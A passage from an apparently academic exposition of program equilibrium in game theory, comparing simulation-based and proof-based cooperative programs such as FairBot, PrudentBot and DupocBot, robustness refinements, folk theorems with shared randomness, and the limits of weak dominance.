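If two of these programs meet, player 1's program will probably run player 2's, which will probably run player 1's again, and so on. At each level, the program has probability ε of cooperating without running anything. The chain continues past n levels with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With ε = 0.1, the average chain has 1/ε = 10 levels, and only about one in 200 is longer than 50. When the chain ends, it ends in cooperation, and each level copies this result to the level above. The two programs therefore cooperate with certainty, even if ε is tiny.

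Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. For this program, the previous rounds are only simulated.

The probability ε must not be too large, or defection would pay. Say that the opponent's program cooperates with probability q when its input is the text of the simulating FairBot. The input is the same in the simulation as in the real game, so the opponent can't cooperate in the one and defect in the other, except by chance. The simulating FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. A player in this Prisoner's Dilemma earns 1, plus 3 times the other's probability of cooperating, minus their own. So the opponent earns

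1 + 3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

This payoff increases with q when ε is below 2/3, so cooperating with certainty is the best reply and earns 3. At ε = 2/3, every q earns 3, and above 2/3 defecting is better. DefectBot, which has q = 0, earns 1 + 3ε.

| ε | DefectBot's payoff against the simulating FairBot | Average length of the chain when two simulating FairBots meet |
|---|---|---|
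| 2/3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 100 |

The simulating FairBot is slightly exploitable because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. Filan called this chain wasteful in his interview with Oesterheld, who largely agreed and suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the result without running every level.

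### Do the two kinds of FairBot cooperate with each other?

One designer may submit the simulating FairBot while another submits the proof-based DupocBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that these two programs cooperate with each other. If we ignore DupocBot's limit on proof length, this again follows from Löb's theorem, applied to the statement "the simulating FairBot cooperates with DupocBot".

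Let P be the statement that the simulating FairBot cooperates with DupocBot. If P is provable, DupocBot cooperates, because it cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will. The simulating FairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. The simulation doesn't start a long chain of simulations, because DupocBot searches for proofs about its opponent and never runs it.

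Oesterheld proves the same for every pair drawn from four programs. These include DupocBot, the simulating FairBot and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". When CIMCIC plays a copy of itself, it can prove this without Löb's theorem, because both halves of the statement are the same.

The fourth program is PrudentBot, which also checks that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The simulating FairBot fails the original version of this check because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε and ε is at most 2/3, any two of the four programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. If θ is larger than 1 − ε, PrudentBot defects against the simulating FairBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none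 of the four.

This is good evidence that the cooperation doesn't depend on one technique, but weaker evidence about programs that people could run. Critch and colleagues are unsure whether existing results in logic guarantee a bounded-proof version of every program in Barasz and colleagues' framework, and Oesterheld notes that the details of PrudentBot's proof search raise open problems.

### Turning robustness into a refinement

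In February 2026, Oesterheld and Filan discussed what to want from a program equilibrium besides a good outcome. Oesterheld wants programs to respond to their opponent's behaviour instead of its syntax. Filan added that programs should run quickly and work well with a broad range of others, and that any failures should be mild. Oesterheld agreed about running time and thought it clear that a harmless deviation should still leave everyone with a decent payoff.

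The two kinds of FairBot respond differently to an opponent that usually, but not always, cooperates. Suppose the opponent in Oesterheld's example, which cooperates 95% of the time, does so against everyone. DupocBot finds no proof that the opponent cooperates, because it sometimes defects, so DupocBot always defects and the opponent earns 0.05. A simulating FairBot with ε = 0.01 cooperates about 95% of the time, and both players earn about 2.9.

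Papers on program games don't usually build this robustness into a solution concept, but some define robust programs. Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if Peano arithmetic proves that they act alike against every program. They call a program behavioural if it provably treats any two equivalent programs alike. They prove that all "modal agents" are behavioural. A modal agent's actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards it and towards simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't.

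One can turn this into a condition on equilibria, although none of these papers uses this wording: *the outcome must stay the same if either program, or both, is replaced by a program that behaves the same against every opponent.* Any equilibrium between two behavioural programs satisfies this condition, but a pair of CliqueBots does not. A program can store CliqueBot's text and cooperate only with an opponent that has exactly that text. This program acts as CliqueBot does against every opponent, but its own text is different, so CliqueBot defects against it while it cooperates with CliqueBot. Replacing one of the two CliqueBots with it changes the payoffs from 3 each to 4 for CliqueBot and 0 for the replacement.

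The CliqueBot with an added comment doesn't violate the condition because, as Filan observed of a similar pair, the two versions behave differently. The original cooperates with a copy of itself, while the commented version defects against the original. To count them as the same program, a designer has to compare them only against opponents that don't check for matching text. But CliqueBot defects against all such opponents, so by this standard it is also the same as DefectBot.

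The definition of a simulation-based program raises a similar problem. Cooper and colleagues value these programs because they treat alike any two programs that act alike. But a program could match text indirectly by running its opponent against CliqueBot and looking at the result. Oesterheld told Filan that the definition is recursive for this reason. It lets a simulation-based program run its opponent only on inputs that are themselves simulation-based programs.

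DupocBot may also treat two programs differently even though they act alike, because it can prove what only one of them will do. For example, a program could spend a very long time searching for a contradiction in arithmetic and cooperate unless it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, this program always cooperates, just as CooperateBot does. But if its search is much longer than DupocBot's, DupocBot will find no proof that it cooperates and will defect. DupocBot therefore satisfies the condition only for opponents whose behaviour is easy enough to prove. The simulating FairBot would cooperate with both programs if it had time to run the slow one.

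A second condition, also newly worded, avoids the question of what counts as the same behaviour. It applies to a class of cooperators and requires that *replacing either program with any other member of the class leave the outcome the same and still an equilibrium.* Oesterheld's four programs form such a class, as long as ε and θ are within his bounds. Critch's theorem provides a much larger one, the G-fair programs that are also unexploitable. These all cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough, and every pair of them is an equilibrium because no deviation against an unexploitable program earns more than 3. If exploitable programs were allowed, the class would include CooperateBot, against which defecting earns more than cooperating.

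This condition is easy to apply, but it is also easy to satisfy by choosing the class badly. A class that contains only CliqueBot satisfies it, as does any set of programs that accept each other using a shared list of texts. To exclude such classes, one needs a reason to think the opponent will come from the larger class.

### What the designer has to expect

The reason to cooperate with differently written cooperators has to come from the designer's beliefs about who wrote the other program. If both players have agreed on a CliqueBot text, submitting it earns 3 and no program does better. If player 2 instead submits the agreed text with probability 1 − δ and the commented version with probability δ, player 1 earns 3 − 2δ by submitting the agreed text, 1 + 2δ by submitting the commented one, and at most 1 with any third text. The agreed text is best when δ is below one half, so a refinement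 that only allows for rare mistakes would keep the CliqueBot equilibrium.

A program that cooperates with differently written cooperators is a better choice than a CliqueBot if the designer expects to meet enough cooperators that other people wrote independently. Suppose that a share f of possible opponents are provable cooperators such as DupocBot, a share c are exact copies of one CliqueBot, a share b are CooperateBots, and the rest always defect. DupocBot earns 2 more than that CliqueBot against the provable cooperators, 2 less against the copies, and 1 less against the CooperateBots, which CliqueBot exploits. DupocBot is therefore the better choice if 2f is greater than 2c + b.

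Independent designers agree on what cooperating means in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they may not in other games. Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem, noting that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn a finite game into a coordination or bargaining game without resolving it. In the demand game, player 1 might submit a program that yields only if it can prove that player 2 shares, while player 2 holds out for (1, 3) with a program that always demands. Neither program's action depends on how the other is written. Player 1's program correctly predicts player 2's action but still fights, and both players get 0.

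## Does requiring such robustness reduce the number of possible outcomes?

A program that compares texts detects every change in the other program and can punish it with certainty, and the folk theorem depends on this. A simulation-based program uses the opponent's code only by running it, so its only information is what the opponent does in some trial runs. It might therefore be able to enforce fewer agreements. If so, a refinement that admits only simulation-based programs would reduce the number of equilibria.

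Under this refinement, an outcome would count only if simulation-based programs can produce it in equilibrium. This restricts the programs that players use in equilibrium, but they may still consider deviating to any program that eventually stops. How much this shrinks the set of outcomes depends mostly on whether the programs have access to the same random numbers.

### Simulations as earlier rounds

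The simulating FairBot cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what its opponent does in a simulation. Oesterheld generalises it to any rule that has an opening action and a response to each action of the opponent. The program plays the opening action with probability ε and otherwise responds to the opponent's simulated action. If the rule is tit for tat, this is the simulating FairBot. The program behaves as the rule would in a repeated game, with each nested simulation corresponding to an earlier round. The innermost run is round 1, the run that started it is round 2, and the run whose action counts is the last round. Each run has probability ε of not starting another, so the repeated game has probability ε of ending after each round. Its discount factor is therefore 1 − ε, the probability that the next round is played.

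For example, let ε be 0.1 and let player 1 submit the simulating FairBot. Player 2 submits a program of the same form that opens with cooperation and afterwards defects whatever the simulation shows. The corresponding repeated game goes like this:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Probability that this round is the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | 0.1 |
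| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0, 4 | 0.09 |
| 3 or later | defects | defects | 1, 1 | 0.81 |

Player 2 expects 0.1 × 3 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.47 in the last round. In the program game, player 2's program cooperates with probability 0.1. Player 1's program cooperates outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies a simulated opponent that cooperates with probability 0.1, so it cooperates with probability 0.19. Player 2's payoff is therefore 1 + 3 × 0.19 − 0.1, which is also 1.47, and player 1 gets 1.11 by either calculation. Player 2's expected total payoff over all rounds is 14.7, and multiplying this by ε again gives 1.47. Player 2 would have earned 3 by submitting a simulating FairBot.

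The correspondence isn't perfect. In the last round of the repeated game, both players cooperate with probability 0.1. In the program game, each program draws its own random numbers, so both cooperate with probability only 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019. This doesn't change expected payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because payoffs there are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of one contribution from each player's action. In other games it matters which actions happen together, and this causes problems for simulation-based programs.

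### Where the 2018 programs fall short

Oesterheld's program responds only to the opponent's most recent action, which causes a problem whenever an agreement requires someone to randomise. In the lopsided deal from earlier, player 1 cooperates 40% of the time and player 2 always cooperates, for payoffs of 3.6 and 1.2. Even if player 1 keeps to the deal, 60% of player 2's simulations show a defection. Player 2's program has to cooperate after each of these to keep the deal, so it never punishes, and player 1 can earn 4 by always defecting.

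So requiring Oesterheld's programs would rule out the hard bargain, but not because it is hard, since an even split fails for the same reason in a trust game from Cooper and colleagues. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then returns either $4 or $2. If player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns each amount about half the time, both expect about $3. Player 1's program can't enforce this, because it can't punish player 2 for returning $2 too often without also punishing the $2 returns that are part of the deal.

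In a three-player game, each program might simulate both opponents with probability 1 − ε and otherwise simulate neither. If ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new runs on average, those start 3.24 more, and so on. Cooper and colleagues' analysis implies that when ε is below one half, such a process ends with probability ε/(1 − ε), or 1/9 here.

The programs could instead simulate one randomly chosen opponent and copy its action. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives every player 1 and each defector keeps 2, this is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. Defecting hurts both of the other players, so nobody needs to know who defected first.

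In some games, it does matter who defected first. Suppose players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3, including themselves, or take 8 for themselves alone. Player 1 can transfer 3 from player 2 to player 3, or from player 3 to player 2. Taking the 8 gains a player 5, so deterring it requires both player 1's fine of 3 and the loss of 3 when the other player retaliates. If player 1's only simulation shows player 3 defecting, player 3 might have defected first or might be retaliating against player 2. If player 3 is retaliating, fining player 3 would give 3 to player 2, who defected first.

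### Fixing the depth in advance

Cooper and colleagues get around these limits with a program that sets the number of earlier rounds before simulating anything. Each program receives the other programs' code and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The number of entries before the first one below ε is the number of earlier rounds. For each earlier round, the program runs every program, including itself, on the same list with some numbers removed from the front. It then applies its rule to everything that happened in those rounds.

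Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list starts with 0.7, 0.4, 0.03. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so the program is in round 3. To find out what happened in round 1, it runs all the programs on the list that starts at 0.03. For round 2, it uses the list that starts at 0.4. Every simulated program has a shorter list and therefore fewer earlier rounds, so the chain of simulations must end.

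With three players and ten earlier rounds, a program that recomputed everything would still start 4¹⁰ − 1 simulations, which is more than a million. Only 30 of these are different, so the program can store their results and reuse them. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is then finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε, as long as the rules are quick to compute. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs stop with probability 1.

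*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an earlier solution for several players, in which a shared random device makes all the simulations end at the same depth. According to Cooper and colleagues, this solution also assumes that a program can read another program's randomisation probabilities, so one simulation of each opponent is enough. Cooper and colleagues' programs get only one action from each simulation, so they need the history to tell an agreed pattern from a deviation. For example, in the trust game, player 2's program can return $4 in odd rounds and $2 in even rounds, and player 1's program can keep the money only after a $2 return in an odd round.

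### What shared random numbers restore

Suppose first that all the programs receive the same list. They then agree on which round they are in and what happened in every earlier round, so the program game matches the last round of the repeated game exactly, including which actions are played together. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. With any number of players and finitely many actions each, these programs can achieve in equilibrium any payoffs that are feasible when players may coordinate their randomising and that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff. The programs must all use the same, small enough ε.

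These include outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover, such as 5 for each firm in the market-entry game.

The theorem leaves open only the outcomes that give some player exactly the minimax payoff. In one such outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 cooperates one third of the time and player 2 always cooperates. Player 2 would gain by defecting in the last round and lose nothing on average from the punishment in later ones. But some such outcomes survive. Two DefectBots give each player exactly 1, and they count as simulation-based because they don't use the opponent's code. The region of equilibrium payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma is unchanged except for part of its edge.

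The programs may also have private random numbers, but the simulations replace any action that depends on these numbers with a special mark. A rule can treat this mark as a deviation, so a player can't avoid punishment by randomising in private.

If nobody supplies a shared list, the players could try to create one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player include a random seed in their program and that the programs combine the seeds, much as Kalai and colleagues' commitment devices add two numbers. But a finite seed allows only a limited number of rounds, and a program that detected it was in the last possible round could defect without risk of being in another program's simulation. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit when the seeds are long, and leave the details for future work. The designers would also have to agree on where each program keeps its seed, which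 is a small version of the coordination problem that simulation was supposed to solve.

### The pirates

The result changes if each program has its own list. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates have stolen 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by running off with some of the gold, or hire a lawyer.

- If everyone cooperates, each gets 10.
- If two or more hire lawyers, each pirate gets 9, whatever the third one does.
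- If one hires a lawyer and nobody defects, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.
- In all other cases, someone defects and at most one pirate has hired a lawyer, who can't be paid and has no effect. The first two defectors in numerical order (or the only one) get 14 each, and everyone else gets 0.

Two pirates can hold the third to 9 by hiring lawyers, so 10 each is above every pirate's minimax payoff and Tennenholtz's programs can enforce it. Simulation-based programs with a shared list can enforce it too. Each program cooperates unless someone has failed to cooperate in an earlier round, in which case it hires a lawyer. A pirate who defects gains 4 if that round is the last, which has probability ε, and loses at least 1 if it isn't, so these programs form an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/5.

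If each program instead has a separate list, pirate 1 can submit a program that finds the first number below ε and defects if the next number is below 0.75. Simulations only remove numbers that come before the first number below ε, so whenever pirate 2's program simulates pirate 1, the result is the same in every round. Pirate 1 defects every time with probability 3/4 and cooperates every time with probability 1/4. The same is true when pirate 3's program simulates pirate 1, but with different random numbers. Pirates 2 and 3 therefore each punish with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 does in the real game.

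If the other two pirates punish by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 from defecting and 10 from cooperating, for an average of 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 13. The expected payoff is 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75. If they punish by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 from every defection because pirate 1 comes first in the order, and the expected payoff is about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues show that no mixture of these punishments lowers the payoff further. Pirate 1 gains by deviating, so the even split isn't an equilibrium.

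With a shared list, the same deviation would fail. The lawyers would appear exactly when pirate 1 defects, except in the unlikely case that there are no earlier rounds. Pirate 1's expected payoff would be about 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 10 = 9.25.

The general condition for these programs has the same form. Let s be the agreed strategies, vᵢ player i's payoff from them, and d a strategy that player i might switch to. If the programs are in equilibrium, the other players must have punishments Pⱼ, which can depend on the action they observe, such that

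uᵢ((1 − q)sᵢ + qd, (1 − q)sⱼ + qPⱼ for every other player j) ≤ vᵢ

for every d and every probability q between 0 and 1. Conversely, the payoffs are attainable if there are punishments that make every such deviation cost player i at least λq, for some fixed λ above zero.

### Can better simulation close the gap?

Other simulation-based programs can do better than this in some games. In another trust game by Cooper and colleagues, player 2 either returns $4 of the $6 or keeps it all. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2 keeps it all with probability q, their expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which is $2.25 when q is 1/4, compared with $2 for always returning $4. But if player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which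 is never more than $2. The second simulation can't start a longer chain of simulations, because player 2's equilibrium program returns $4 without simulating anything.

Repeated sampling doesn't help the pirates. The depth of a run is the length of the longest chain of simulations inside it. A run can only contain simulations of lower depth, so if pirate 1 defects only at depth d or more, the other programs can detect this only in runs of depth d + 1 or more.

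Let d be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose that pirate 1 defects whenever its program reaches depth d. If the others punish by defecting, pirate 1 still gets at least 0.75 × 14 = 10.5, so they have to hire lawyers. Punishing pirate 1 takes two lawyers, so even if pirate 3 always hired one, pirate 2 would have to hire one with a probability x high enough that pirate 1's expected gain, 4 × 0.75 × (1 − x), is no more than the expected loss, x. So x must be at least 3/4, and pirate 2's program must reach depth d + 1 at least that often.

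But then pirate 2 could defect at depth d + 1 or more. By the same calculation, pirate 1's program would have to reach depth d + 2 at least 3/4 of the time, which contradicts the assumption that d is the largest such depth. So if no program punishes others by running forever, simulation-based programs with separate random numbers cannot enforce the even split. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which payoffs such programs can reach.

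### Which of the earlier equilibria survive

The payoffs in this Prisoner's Dilemma are additively separable. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove that even with separate lists, their programs can reach every payoff that is feasible by independent randomising and gives each player strictly more than the minimax payoff. These programs can therefore enforce the lopsided deal, which Oesterheld's programs can't.

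One way to enforce it is to replace player 1's randomising with a fixed schedule. Suppose ε is 0.01, player 1 cooperates in the second and fourth of every five rounds and defects in the others, and player 2 always cooperates. The expected payoffs are then 3.60 and 1.20 to two decimal places. If either player departs from the schedule, both programs defect from then on. Either player would gain 1 by defecting once when the schedule requires cooperation. Player 1 would then lose about 2.6 per round, and player 2 about 0.2, over an average of 99 further rounds.

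The demand game doesn't have additively separable payoffs, so the general condition applies. To test the (2, 2) outcome, suppose player 2 demands with probability q and player 1's program fights with probability q in response. Player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + q) = 2 − q − q², which is less than 2 when q > 0, so both the outcome and the threat to fight survive.

The wasteful outcome (1.2, 1.2), where player 1 fights 40% of the time, is not an equilibrium for these programs if they have separate lists of random numbers. If player 1 deviates by always yielding with probability q and otherwise playing as before, and player 2's program responds by demanding with probability q, player 1 expects (0.6 + 0.4q)(2 − q). At q = 1/4 this is 1.225, so player 1 gains by deviating. With a shared list, the outcome is an equilibrium. Ruling out shared random numbers isn't a good way to eliminate wasteful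 outcomes, though, because it also eliminates the pirates' even split.

Requiring robustness rules out CliqueBot and other programs that match texts, but it rules out hardly any outcomes when the programs share random numbers. It addresses the complaint that players must guess each other's exact code, but not the complaint that too many outcomes are possible.

Even the complaint about guessing doesn't go away completely. Cooper and colleagues note that when the agreement is for each player to play one fixed action, a player can switch programs without changing anyone's payoff, as long as the new program always plays that action against the others. This covers mutual cooperation, but in the lopsided deal player 2's program has to expect a particular schedule. If player 1's program cooperated with 40% probability in each round, it would match the schedule for the first five rounds only about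 3.5% of the time, so player 2's program would usually punish it even though it cooperates as often as agreed on average. A rule that counted how often player 1 cooperates over a long history could accept other schedules, but it would have to leave small deviations unpunished.

### What the designer has to accept

The refinement assumes that a rational designer responds only to behaviour. Filan compared this to a question in decision theory about which tests of a decision procedure are fair. One can make any procedure look bad by imagining someone who punches whoever uses it and pays everyone else a million dollars. Oesterheld replied that most people would probably agree that in a fair test the outcome should depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides, though he doubts that this condition is enough to make a test fair.

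The refinement also assumes that the designer can run the opponent's program under controlled conditions. Cooper and colleagues' programs choose the random numbers that a simulated program receives, and the simulated program can't detect the simulation. A program that could check the time or draw random numbers from its own hardware would break this assumption, and might cooperate in simulations but defect in the real game. The opponent's program also has to stop. Programs of Cooper and colleagues' type stop against each other with probability 1, but against other programs this is guaranteed only under certain conditions, such as when the other program runs finitely many simulations and doesn't simulate itself.

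Text comparison becomes more attractive when running the opponent takes a lot of computation. Filan described a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for short JavaScript programs that disqualified any program that ran for too long. Many entrants had their programs search the opponent's code for a string that indicated cooperation, and he thought such simple checks were better than nothing for anyone who couldn't write something smarter. But these checks are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words, and he thought the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

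## Can a program be required to respond well to every opponent?

A program that ignores how its opponent is written can still respond badly to it. FairBot, for example, cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 3, although it could earn 4 by defecting. Two FairBots still form an equilibrium, because neither player submits CooperateBot.

A stricter condition would require a program to do well against every possible opponent. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) quotes the economist Ken Binmore's 1987 statement that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". Binmore compares a player without this capacity to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that the play was correct.

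LaVictoire and colleagues think we treat CooperateBot too much like a person if we say FairBot is right to be kind to it because it trusts everybody. In their example, someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate into a more harmful form, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels they ought to repay the virus by spreading it.

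### PrudentBot's extra check

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct FairBot's mistake. It cooperates if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

1. Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. Peano arithmetic, with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason that FairBot is. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 4.

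Without the added axiom, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. Anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms, including that DefectBot cooperates, so one must first prove that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The added axiom is that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which reduces the proof to one line.

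PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot only because a proof is missing, so a version that used plain Peano arithmetic for both conditions would defect against its own copies. With the stronger system, the second condition holds for both FairBot and PrudentBot. Löb's theorem then establishes the first condition, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, as do two copies of PrudentBot, by the same argument as for two FairBots.

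PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts towards a third program because it can't otherwise distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Suppose a program checks only what it can prove about the opponent's action towards itself. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, and so does CooperateBot. The program can prove the same thing about both opponents, so it must treat them alike. Barasz and colleagues prove that any modal agent of this simple kind that reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

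### Punishment for the treatment of third programs

PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, and other programs can likewise check how PrudentBot treats CooperateBot. Let ChivalryBot be a program that cooperates if its opponent provably cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot passes this check, but PrudentBot fails it. The table shows what the program in each row earns.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot | against ChivalryBot |
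|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Against each of the first four opponents, PrudentBot earns at least as much as any other program in the table. Against ChivalryBot, it earns 2 less than FairBot. If only these five opponents are possible, PrudentBot is a better choice than FairBot when CooperateBot is more than twice as common as ChivalryBot.

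ChivalryBot is named after a strategy in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026). In this game, a "dictator" either splits a sum of money equally with a recipient or takes all of it. The strategies are short documents in English. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Every strategy plays both roles against every other.

Chivalry, one of the nine strategies in the tournament, treats recipients as they would treat someone who always shares. Another, Cooperation coalition, takes from anyone who shares with exploiters, which includes anyone who always shares. Each therefore takes from the other because of how the other treats a third party. Glass calculates that with a sum of 60, exploiting those who always share is worthwhile only if there are more than about five of them for every strategy like Chivalry. The threshold is higher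 than in the Prisoner's Dilemma above because the loss from not receiving a share is about five times what a dictator gains by taking.

Barasz and colleagues show that the difficulty is general. Every program does worse against some opponent than another program would. For any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Against this opponent, X earns at most 1, and every other program earns at least 3.

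This opponent singles out X by its text, but similar opponents exist even if only modal agents, which ignore how a program is written, are allowed. If two modal agents act differently against a third, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. It checks, in a strong enough proof system, whether its opponent treats the third agent as the first does. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates if it is provable that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot each earn 1.

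This limits what weak dominance can rule out. One program weakly dominates another if it never earns less, whatever the opponent submits, and sometimes earns more. According to the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), many game theorists consider it irrational to choose a weakly dominated strategy. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent's cooperation is worth at least 3 and its defection at most 1, so for any two modal agents that act differently, each does better than the other against some opponent. A rule against weakly dominated programs therefore excludes no modal agent, not even CooperateBot.

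Glass found that always sharing and always taking are weakly dominated among the nine strategies in the tournament. If someone added a document that shares only with the exact text of the always-take strategy, no other strategy would dominate always taking. Glass's rules exclude such secret handshakes, which is reasonable for a tournament but is still an assumption about who the opponents are.

### Opponents that are hard to predict

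An opponent can also be hard to cooperate with even if it punishes no one. Barasz and colleagues describe WaitFairBot, which uses Peano arithmetic with K added axioms, each stating that the system up to that point is consistent. It cooperates if the resulting system is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates.

The system is consistent, but proving this requires a system stronger than WaitFairBot's own. FairBot therefore finds no proof that WaitFairBot cooperates, and both defect. A FairBot with a stronger proof system would cooperate with this WaitFairBot but would fail in the same way at some larger K. Barasz and colleagues state, without including their long proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. CooperateBot earns 3 against WaitFairBot for every K.

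Another example is JustBot, which cooperates with an opponent if it is provable that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so the two programs act alike against every opponent. But against an opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text, JustBot cooperates and earns 0, while FairBot earns 3. A program's responses to its opponents therefore don't determine how much it earns, or even whether it can be exploited. Barasz and colleagues point out that no modal agent can exploit JustBot, since modal agents can't distinguish it from FairBot.

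Barasz and colleagues still regard PrudentBot as good enough for the modal agents one might expect to encounter. These include programs that ignore predictions of the opponent's behaviour, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and programs that use them, such as FairBot. They don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. But they could not turn this into a formal criterion, and they list finding a natural definition of optimality among modal agents as an open problem.

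### An unexploitable program that PrudentBot rejects

Perhaps PrudentBot should at least cooperate with every modal agent that is as careful as FairBot. *Is there only one FairBot?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a modal agent must be FairBot under another description if it looks only at how the opponent acts towards it, can't be exploited, and cooperates with its own copies.

A commenter replied that the answer is yes for the simplest programs, which check only for a proof that the opponent cooperates, a proof that it defects, or a proof of a contradiction. Only four of these programs are unexploitable, and of those only FairBot cooperates with itself. But the answer is no if a program can check for proofs that something is provable. The counterexample, which one might call DoubleFairBot, cooperates if it is provable that the opponent's cooperation is provable.

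The argument can be checked step by step:

- **It cooperates with itself.** Let P be the statement that DoubleFairBot cooperates with its copy. If P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable, as in the first step of the proof of Löb's theorem. DoubleFairBot then cooperates, so P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
- **It is unexploitable.** If it cooperates, Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent's cooperation is provable. Since everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true, the opponent's cooperation is provable, and therefore the opponent cooperates.
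- **PrudentBot defects against it.** DoubleFairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if Peano arithmetic proves that "DefectBot cooperates" is provable. Since DefectBot provably defects, this would mean that Peano arithmetic proves its own inconsistency. To rule this out, one has to prove that Peano arithmetic remains consistent when one adds the axiom that it is consistent. But the result of adding this axiom is the very system that PrudentBot uses for its second check, and that system can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore finds no proof that DoubleFairBot defects against DefectBot.

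DoubleFairBot then defects against PrudentBot as well, and each earns 1. In every other pairing of FairBot, PrudentBot and DoubleFairBot, including each program with a copy of itself, both would earn 3.

A reply to the comment attributes the failure to the limits of what PrudentBot can prove. DoubleFairBot is unexploitable, but the proof system in PrudentBot's second check can't prove this, because it can't even prove that DoubleFairBot defects against DefectBot. LaVictoire and colleagues had already noted that a stronger system in that check would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no risk. With one more consistency axiom, PrudentBot would cooperate with DoubleFairBot. It would still not cooperate with the version that requires a proof of a proof of a proof, and for any fixed number of added axioms there is some such program with which it would not cooperate.

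These programs don't punish anybody, and none of them depends on how its opponent is written. So two modal agents written independently may defect against each other, even if neither can be exploited and each cooperates with copies of itself.

### Weak dominance in the demand game

In the demand game, the (2, 2) outcome depends on player 1's threat to fight, although yielding is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does. One might therefore expect weak dominance to remove programs that fight.

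Call the programs that ignore their input AlwaysYield, AlwaysShare and AlwaysDemand, and consider two others:

- T, for player 1, yields to AlwaysShare and to the exact text of S. It fights everyone else.
- S, for player 2, runs the opponent's program with AlwaysDemand as its input. It shares if the result is Fight, and otherwise demands.

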